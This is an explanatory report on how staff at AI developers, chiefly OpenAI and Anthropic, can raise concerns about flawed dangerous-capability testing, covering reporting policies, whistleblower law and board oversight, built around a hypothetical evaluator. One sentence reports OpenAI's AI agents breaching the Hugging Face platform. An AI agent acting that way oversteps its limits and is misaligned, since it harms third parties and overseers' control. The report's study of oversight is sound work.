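# How employees and outsiders raise concerns about AI developers' risk assessment

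## Risk assessment policies and the people who see them fail

A risk assessment policy is a developer's written set of rules for testing an AI model for severe dangers and for deciding what must be in place before the company trains the model further, uses it internally or releases it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, write these rules themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all build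 on them, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out.

Employees run the tests and write up the results, so they are often the first to notice that a colleague skipped a test or that a test measured the wrong thing. Their options depend on whom they are allowed to tell, who can change the decision, and whether the law protects them from retaliation by their employer.

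### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it lays out each step. Some details will probably change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document now that its models were approaching or reaching the most serious danger levels.

Risk assessment starts with testing for a dangerous ability. OpenAI tracks three: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it can do. Testers have to try as hard as a determined attacker would. OpenAI therefore calls for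 testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI regards a one-off result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

Staff then compare the result with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. No test score corresponds exactly to these definitions, so OpenAI picks a score in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. An internal group then weighs that score together with other evidence, including how sound the test was. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its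 legal duties, calls this "a holistic judgment".

In August 2026, after several days of testing its unreleased model Astra and asking experts for their assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cyberattack (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason for alarm is a cautious use of discretion, but the same discretion would also allow a less cautious decision.

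When a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, restrict access to trusted customers and tighten security around the model's files. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them even during development. If the scores stay below the preset levels, however, the internal group may recommend no further action. A test that understates a dangerous ability can therefore prevent every later step, so much of what follows concerns the quality of tests.

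The last step is the decision to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because more time was needed to meet its safety standards.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, evaluation results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel makes recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept. The chief executive also appoints the panel's members to one-year terms and can act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster" under OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's first policy instead gave a formal role to a single named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

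Even who does the testing can be in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The board of directors oversees the executives, usually through committees. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information from executives and review their decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

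A manager who agrees with a worried evaluator can argue her case, but he works for the person who decides. The board can overrule that person and, in most companies, replace them. OpenAI's directors are also under an unusual requirement to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this condition when OpenAI restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). An executive with a launch date to meet has more to balance. But a board can use these powers only on problems it hears about.

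### An evaluator and her manager

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in California runs the biology test on a new model ten days before launch. The model scores just below the level at which the company would treat it as able to help a novice make a biological weapon. She reads the transcripts and finds that the model refused to answer about a tenth of the questions and that the scoring script marked each refusal wrong. She also had time for only one attempt per question, whereas a patient attacker would ask again. She thinks the model would reach the company's threshold in a proper test.

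Her manager has read the same transcripts and thinks the model would have failed most of the questions it refused to answer. Two biologists who tried the model for him were unimpressed. He signs the report, and the launch stays on schedule.

This hypothetical case could happen without anyone being dishonest. Depending on the details, the evaluator could be making any of four complaints.

One possible concern is that the company broke its own policy. If the policy requires testing a model version that almost never refuses, as OpenAI's does, a test on a version that refused a tenth of the questions arguably violated it. The documented breaches are minor. Anthropic's policy change log (2026) lists several shortfalls that the company found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended.

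Another complaint is that everyone followed the policy but the policy is too weak. An employee might think it sets the threshold too high, or that it tests whether a model helps novices when she worries about trained biologists. A change of wording can turn one complaint into another. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. By April 2026, Anthropic said it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. An employee who wanted a pause would now more likely have to argue that the policy asks too little, where she could once have pointed to a pledge. She would also need to check which version applies, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, was the fifth in under five months.

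The evaluator thinks the assessment was rushed or badly done. Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed the first year of its policy. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one, or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. That seems sensible, though someone worried about rapid progress between tests could say it weakens the policy.

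Finally, public statements may misdescribe what happened. If the launch document claims that the company tested the model at full strength, the transcripts contradict that claim, regardless of what the model can do.

### Why some of these complaints involve no breach of law

The law treats the four complaints differently. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, explains that SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation, and that false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can also violate the statute.

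California requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it, so a developer that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it appears to have complied. If the framework promises only a holistic judgment based on the available evidence, a mediocre test followed by a judgment may well satisfy it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more detailed standards for quality. It calls for adequate time, staff and access to the model, and recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. A severely rushed test might therefore fall short of the code without breaking California law.

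Even a broken promise may fall outside the statute, depending on which document contains it. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go further than the law requires. Someone who catches the company breaking a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may have found a broken policy and no violation of SB 53. (A lawyer could argue the other side, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices.)

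Protection against retaliation, meaning harm done to someone for raising a concern, often depends on what the person reported. An employee who reports a suspected violation of law is fairly well protected. One who reports that a lawful policy is too lax, or that a lawful test was poor, generally needs another basis for protection. SB 53 offers one to staff who work on risk assessment if they have information showing a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who doubts a score needs several more steps of argument to show such a danger. The technical complaints that only insiders can make are therefore often the ones with the least certain protection. This problem became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

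### Whom she tells, and what she has to believe

If the evaluator tells her manager or a colleague that the score looks too low, she is sharing a concern. She need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and most such conversations probably end there. If she uses a channel the company provides for raising concerns, such as a compliance team or an anonymous line, she makes an internal report. A report to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature is an external report, and telling the press or posting online is public disclosure. The word "whistleblowing" can apply to several of these routes, because it means an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it.

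The routes differ in who can act on a concern and in what the person raising it risks. A colleague may be able to rerun the test within days. A regulator can impose a penalty but may need months to understand the problem. A journalist can do neither, though publicity may prompt people who can. Kodama and Chen suggest consulting a lawyer before using even an internal channel, as well as before going to the authorities, because how someone makes a disclosure can affect whether the law protects it.

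Two standards of belief recur in these rules, good faith and reasonable cause. A reporter acts in good faith if she is sincere, and has reasonable cause if the facts she knows would support her belief. She can meet both standards and still be wrong. California uses both. Large developers must run an anonymous internal process for staff who believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation depends on reasonable cause. If the evaluator only has a hunch that the model is more capable than it appears, she may be sincere but have little to support her belief. The transcripts, the number of refusals in them, and the way the scoring script treated those refusals give her something closer to reasonable cause. She would still have it if a later test proved her manager right.

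### Why outsiders rarely see the problem

A score below the threshold in a launch document could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A reader would need the transcripts, the test settings and some knowledge of how much time the team had to tell which. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for release, but may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. Its employees may ask for a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. An evaluator who ran the test does not need the summary. Anthropic chose to publish the fact that its testing lacked some elicitation techniques, which is how the public knows about it.

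In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safety work from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access covers unreleased models, training data and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

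These are improvements over reading launch documents. But as ITPro describes them, all four assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. None covers biology tests, so the evaluator's discovery would probably not reach anyone new.

### The company's side

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Transcripts of a biology test may contain the instructions that the test is meant to keep from attackers, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors.

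The disagreement may also be honest. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has a similar difficulty with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats them as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. When the science is this unsettled, two competent people can interpret the same transcripts differently, and the manager may well be right.

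Someone has to make the final decision, because an evaluator can always ask for one more test. If every objection stopped a launch, the most cautious employee would set the schedule. OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot block a decision by withholding its view makes sense for this reason. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra is some evidence against that allegation.

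The need for a final decision is a good reason not to give the evaluator a veto, but it doesn't justify keeping her objection from the advisory group or the board. Their members can weigh it against the manager's reading and still approve the launch.

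## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An evaluator who still thinks a risk score is too low after her manager has signed the report needs a way to reach the people who decide on the launch without going through him. Large developers have internal channels for this, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California requires them to offer an anonymous one. Most companies keep the rules of these channels private, but OpenAI has published its reporting policy and Anthropic has published part of its own, so anyone can see what would probably happen to her complaint at either company.

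### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Much depends on whether OpenAI classifies a report as misconduct or as an AI Safety Concern. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. Examples include fraud, harassment and leaking information to the press. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society.

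Staff can report either kind of concern to Compliance, the team that oversees the review of reports, or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) wrote when it announced the new policy that the line has been open around the clock since April 2024. After a concern is reported, the procedure depends on which kind it is.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
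| Other places to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal or the security investigators | Ordinary work discussions, which OpenAI prefers |
| Who looks into it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline |
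| Update to the reporter | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

Someone who reports a colleague for padding expenses can expect to hear back within a month, but the company has set no deadline for responding to a report that a model may help build a weapon.

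In a safety review, Compliance tries to determine whether "the right decision makers are making or have made an AI Safety ..." with sufficient information. It may refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, and take no further action.

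OpenAI states that its process for handling safety concerns is not a formal investigation. In a Misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. The policy requires none of those steps for a safety concern. Compliance could conclude that the Safety Advisory Group considered a test result without anyone assessing whether the test was sound.

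There is a decent argument for keeping the process informal. Two scientists can disagree about elicitation without either having done anything wrong, and a manager who expects an investigator to question him about every disputed score may start writing less down. OpenAI says the process should improve safety decisions by giving staff more ways to contribute. The drawback is that reviewers can stop early, and the person who raised a concern may get no finding on it.

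The line between safety concerns and Misconduct is also hard to apply. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts "intentional violations" of its AI policies as Misconduct. A reporter can often tell that a test broke the rules, but rarely whether her manager intended it to, which an investigation would normally establish. The policy defines Misconduct to cover any violation of OpenAI policy and gives intentional violations of AI policies only as an example, so a reporter could argue that a careless breach counts too.

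OpenAI's definition of good faith combines the two standards of belief that California law treats separately. A person making a report must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", but doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Anyone who knowingly makes a false report loses protection. The policy leaves unclear what happens to someone who is sincere but has little evidence.

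### What changed after 2024

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) sent complaints about business or policy choices, including research plans and launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. The evaluator's complaint would probably have gone to the team whose test she was criticising. The policy also asked people raising concerns not to conduct their own investigations, which would have made it awkward for her to rerun the test before complaining. The 2026 policy drops that request from its main text and gives her a reviewer outside her team.

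OpenAI's 2024 policy was arguably better for an employee raising a concern in two respects. Its examples of reportable concerns included violations, intentional or not, of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, and it promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of alleged misconduct. Under the new policy, a careless breach of a testing rule seems to fall into the category that gets no formal investigation. The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to find out who had sent an anonymous report, a ban that does not appear in the main text of the new policy.

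The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy with outside specialists and shared its criticisms with the company. According to AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the revised policy at least partly addresses eight of the nonprofit's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so it is hard to know how much they influenced the result.

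The critical improvements were a larger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines. AIWI was generous in counting the deadlines, since the policy sets them only for Misconduct. The Misconduct procedure may also include a check-in with the reporter 30 to 45 days after certain cases close, such as those about retaliation or harassment. An employee whose boss punishes her for raising a safety concern could report the retaliation as Misconduct and get the faster procedure, but only after the harm has happened.

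AIWI found gaps in OpenAI's policy that matter more to the evaluator. OpenAI describes no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome or take the matter directly to the board's safety committee. The policy doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and executives, and it doesn't provide for publishing the number of reports or their outcomes. AIWI also found no commitment to some things that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation. It accepts that OpenAI may do some of this without having written it down, but an employee deciding whether to report has no way of knowing whether it does.

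A company's written promises to employees who raise concerns may be weaker than they look. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't remove them. US technology companies typically employ people at will, so they can dismiss them without giving a reason. If no whistleblower statute covers an OpenAI evaluator's complaint, the evaluator may not be able to sue the company for breaking its own ban on retaliation.

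### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its policy

Anthropic staff can report possible violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) under a narrower policy, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic published a version in December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes its terms. Anthropic released an update to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The company says the update expanded the reporting channels, aligned the policy with the rewritten RSP and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

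In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and anonymous ones passed through a platform from Navex, an outside company. A report about the officer himself went to Anthropic's president. By July 2026 the rules were somewhat different. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. (A president who also sits on the board would satisfy both versions of that last rule, so the change may be smaller than it looks.)

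The officer who receives employees' reports also approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of the risk assessments, and he makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. An employee who reports a flawed assessment may therefore be writing to the person who accepted it and who has the main say in whether the flaw breaches the policy.

Anthropic commits to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it substantiates, and document both the reports and the findings. The board hears about reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. These commitments are firmer than OpenAI's for safety concerns because they require an investigation. But the RSP sets no specific deadline for investigating and includes no promise to share the findings with the person who made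 the report.

AIWI read Anthropic's December policy as written for employees and board members, although research partners and evaluation organisations also seemed to be allowed to use the channel. It planned to ask the company how far coverage extended. It welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews, and called that commitment a first among frontier developers.

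The noncompliance channel does not cover concerns that the RSP's own requirements are too weak. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public summary of its practices updated in July 2026, lists two other main channels: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Someone who wants a stricter threshold would presumably use the forum, though the hub describes only the noncompliance channel as anonymous.

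Anthropic said publicly in December that other policies, which it had not published, cover breaches of the law. According to the hub, the RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic uses a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The channel with the most public detail is therefore the one for the voluntary policy. An outsider cannot tell from the hub where an employee should report a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework.

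### The evaluator tries both procedures

Suppose the evaluator works at OpenAI and has a reasonable case that a test with so many refusals did not comply with the company's Preparedness Framework. She has already raised this with her manager, and now she writes to Compliance.

Compliance would probably treat her report as a safety concern, because she has no sign that her manager broke the rule on purpose. Safety concerns have no deadline. Even if she had alleged Misconduct, OpenAI could keep to its schedule by giving her an update on the thirtieth day, almost three weeks after the launch. The policy doesn't provide for delaying a release during a review.

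The compliance officer then consults people who understand biology tests, who may well include the manager or the two biologists who tried the model for him. They tell her that the model would have failed the refused questions anyway. She also learns that the score went to the Safety Advisory Group in the usual way. She concludes that the right people are making the decision, and the report goes no further, with the test never rerun.

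The evaluator could improve her chances by reporting that the Safety Advisory Group doesn't know the script marked refusals as wrong answers, rather than that the score is too low. A complaint about the score would start an argument about biology that Compliance can't settle. But Compliance does have to decide whether the decision-makers have enough information, and an officer with no scientific training can check that by looking at what the group received. The remedy might be a one-page correction, or a second run with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

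At Anthropic, she would first have to decide whether a poor test is a breach at all. The informal inquiry introduced in February 2026 should help, because it lets her ask before accusing anyone. But the rules have become less specific. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped some of its fixed testing requirements, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, arguing that particular methods go out of date. The current RSP commits the company to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, including whether one attempt per question counts as significant effort.

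She could send her report to the executive outside his reporting line, and someone would have to investigate. If the report stalled, it would most likely be when the investigator made a finding. The investigator could agree that the test was weak but decide that it broke no rule and mark the report as unsubstantiated.

Her objection might get further as ordinary criticism, which would not require her to allege a breach. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. While drafting one, it asks staff to point out weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback along with the draft. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so a launch in ten days could easily fall between two of them.

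### When only four people saw the result

An anonymous reporting line lets a company and a person raising a concern exchange messages without the company learning her name. On a typical platform, she describes her concern on a web page, receives a password and logs in later to answer questions. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata (the technical traces of a connection) that would reveal who sent a report, and that any request for more information goes through the line.

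The contents of a report can still reveal who wrote it. Suppose four people saw the biology result before launch: the evaluator, her manager and the two biologists. If Compliance asks the manager about refusals and a scoring script, he can guess that the evaluator sent the report, because she has already complained to him about the score and the biologists have told him they were unimpressed by the model.

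The refusals, the script and the single attempt per question identify her, but they are also her evidence. If she left them out, she would be telling Compliance only that a score might be wrong. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a Misconduct report that is too vague, and a vague safety concern is unlikely to be easier to investigate.

OpenAI restricts who sees a report to a limited number of people with a need to know. In the European Union, it also promises not to disclose, without consent, information that could indirectly reveal the reporter's identity, unless the law requires it. The evaluator needs this protection because the manager could recognise her even if no one named her. But the promise appears only in the policy's EU appendix, and she works in California. AIWI noted the same gap for employees elsewhere.

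An anonymous complaint is harder to trace when many people have the same information. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could complain that the public version is misleading. But few of them would have seen the raw transcripts of a particular test, so a complaint based on those transcripts would be easier to trace.

An anonymous report can also make retaliation harder to prove. If the evaluator's manager gives her a poor review next month, he can claim he didn't know who had complained. Since he could easily guess it was her, she may be better off giving Compliance her name, asking for confidentiality and keeping a note of the date. She should be careful about keeping anything else, because OpenAI's examples of Misconduct include taking company documents outside its systems, unless the law protects doing so.

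AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report wrongdoing seem to try their employer first, so people who report internally would account for most of the retaliation cases even if internal reports were no more dangerous than external ones.

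### Whether compliance staff and lawyers have a conflict of interest

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected to the central role OpenAI's legal team then had in receiving complaints, because the same lawyers would be responsible for responding on the company's behalf. AIWI shares this concern and quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint to the government. AIWI also raises attorney-client privilege, which can keep a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege over discussions of a report, so an employee who later sued for retaliation might be unable to see what the lawyers and managers wrote about her.

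OpenAI has since given Compliance the coordinating role. Staff can still report Misconduct to Legal, which is still one of the teams that handle suspected violations, so the conflict is smaller but remains.

A company lawyer's duty is to the company, which is different from a duty to meet the launch date, so whether the lawyer will help an evaluator depends on the complaint. If the evaluator has evidence that the company is about to publish a false claim about catastrophic risk, a competent lawyer will want to know, because the company could be fined. If the test was lawful but poor, the lawyer has less reason to help, and might even see a written objection as a new problem, since it could be produced in court after an accident.

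OpenAI argues for keeping most safety concerns in normal work discussions because assessing them "can be a high context endeavor". The argument has merit. A compliance officer can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer, so she needs someone who understands the test. An independent reviewer without technical help would probably defer to whoever sounded most confident.

Safety reviews can require technical experts, but in a specialised field, the obvious person to ask about a biology test may be the manager who approved it. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a Misconduct report, but the policy mentions no such check on the experts consulted in a safety review. Adding one seems easy, and so does asking a biologist from outside the team.

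In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the option that gave their whistleblowing staff the most independence. They reported that these staff could open investigations without management's approval, including investigations of senior managers, and could hire outside experts. These answers are self-reported. Two months later, OpenAI said in a new policy that its safety reviews are not formal investigations, so it is unclear whether the independence it reported extends to those reviews.

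Anthropic's arrangement offers more technical knowledge, because the Responsible Scaling Officer regularly deals with risk assessments. His conflict of interest is also greater, since he approves releases. Letting staff take concerns to another executive instead is a sensible fix, although that executive presumably still answers to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer.

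### Companies that keep their policies private

Outsiders can make these criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic because the two companies published their rules. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison that also includes the French developer Mistral, shows that all three had at least disclosed that a policy exists. No company in the comparison published figures on how its system performs. Microsoft is in neither AIWI's comparison nor the Future of Life Institute's survey.

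Google DeepMind told the institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI does not count the code as a published whistleblowing policy. Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the institute's survey, according to Fortune (2025).

xAI said it had a policy that was not public. Its explanation in an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, in July 2025, was that the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a reason for telling employees about it, which a company can do without publishing anything. AIWI replies to arguments of this kind that job applicants and regulators also have an interest in the rules, and that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. The EU's code of practice points the same way. As the Future of Life Institute notes, it gives publishing the policy on a company's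 website as one way to make it readily available to staff. At least one company was hostile to the idea. The Information reported that an unnamed developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

The survey answers also show that the scope of these policies varies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs covered violations of law, breaches of the company's safety framework, credible safety concerns that involve no rule violation, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about what a model can do. Anthropic's published policy is much narrower, so the rest must be in private documents. OpenAI, answering before its 2026 revision, selected all of these except misleading statements.

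xAI selected only violations of law. An evaluator there whose biology test was lawful but badly designed would have had no claim under that policy, however good her transcripts were. She would have needed to use the channel that California requires, and to argue that the flaw in the test pointed to a catastrophic risk.

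## How a concern reaches the board

A compliance officer can ask a team to correct a score but can't overrule a chief executive who wants to launch the model. The board of directors can, but most directors have other jobs and usually rely on executives for what they know about a biology test. A complaint about an executive's decision may therefore have to go through that executive before it reaches anyone who could reverse it.

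A concern can reach the board in four ways. Compliance staff or a responsible officer can escalate it if they think it deserves the directors' attention. The company can give staff a direct line to a named director or committee. It can send the directors a periodic account of all the reports it receives. Or an employee can write to a director without any procedure for doing so.

| Route | Who can block the message | Who can edit it | When it arrives |
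|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation by compliance staff or an officer | Whoever decides on escalation | The same person, and anyone who drafts the briefing | When that person chooses |
| Direct line to a named director or committee | Only the recipient, unless staff screen the messages | No one, unless staff screen the messages | At once |
| Periodic account of all reports | No one, if the company must include every report | Whoever compiles the account | Up to three months later, if quarterly |
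| Unsolicited approach by an employee | Only the recipient | No one | At once |

In principle, an unsolicited letter works as well as a direct line to the board, and anyone at any company can send one. But the sender takes a bigger risk, because she may break a confidentiality rule, will probably annoy the executives she bypassed, and can't cite a policy as her reason for writing.

### From OpenAI's staff to its safety committee

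OpenAI relies mostly on escalation. If the evaluator worked there, her test result and her complaint about it would go through separate channels. The result would go through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, but it has to know there is a reason to ask.

Her complaint goes to Compliance, which may pass it to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board's committee. OpenAI says the choice depends on what is "appropriate" but doesn't explain how to decide that. The advisory group has already accepted the score, and senior leaders may have set the launch date, so either could end up handling a complaint about their own judgement. OpenAI also expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, which here would mean the evaluator's manager passing on a complaint about his own report.

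A complaint that reaches the board may have lost its detail on the way. If an employee complains about how a scoring script treated refusals, compliance might tell the board committee that a member of staff had questions about elicitation, and that subject-matter experts had looked into them and were satisfied. The summary could be true, but a director who read it would have no reason to ask about the script.

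Compliance may notify the board's Audit Committee, which oversees the accounts, of a report of Misconduct if the allegations are serious enough. If the evaluator alleged that her manager had deliberately broken a testing rule, her report might reach that committee but not the one that oversees safety.

OpenAI's safety committee is a better recipient of concerns than it was at first. When the company set it up in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

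There is a reasonable case for screening. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include biased or misleading outputs, and a handful of part-time directors can't look into every bad answer a chatbot gives. But the company could screen by rule, for instance by requiring Compliance to forward, in the reporter's own words, any complaint about a test that supports a pending launch.

OpenAI's policy doesn't list directors among the people who take safety concerns, but it doesn't forbid the evaluator from writing to one. Its ban on retaliation covers anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and mentions no particular channel. However, OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as Misconduct, and an outside director may well read his mail on another employer's system, so sending him the transcripts could give OpenAI a separate reason to discipline her. She would be safer describing the problem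 in a few lines and telling him where the files are.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's staff can bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer when they report a concern, and a complaint about his conduct must go to at least one director. The board also receives a quarterly account of all reports. If the officer decided that the evaluator's test broke no rule, he would still have to tell the directors about her report, though he or his staff would presumably write the description.

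The director who receives a complaint about the officer could be Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, lists her as both president and chair of the board. Her brother Dario is the chief executive.

The evaluator might prefer to write to the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and could probably follow an argument about a biology test. It is unclear from Anthropic's public documents whether staff can write to the committee directly.

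If the directors disagreed about delaying a launch, the result could depend on who breaks a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic's rules before it went public. The board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Three of the six sitting directors had been put there by an outside trust. If those three had voted to delay a launch and the other three had not, Amodei would have settled a dispute about his own decision. The rules may have changed since.

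That outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) explained that the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no equity in the company when it announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined. Other trustees include the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

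The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it regular briefings, the right to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and a veto over who does the review. According to GovAI, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if it justifies going ahead partly on the ground that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

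A trustee who heard from the evaluator could therefore ask for an outside review. This is the most useful of these powers in this case, since removing a director over a disputed test score would be out of proportion. But the review would cover a Risk Report, so it would probably come after the launch. Anthropic's public rules describe briefings from the company to the trust, but no channel from staff to trustees.

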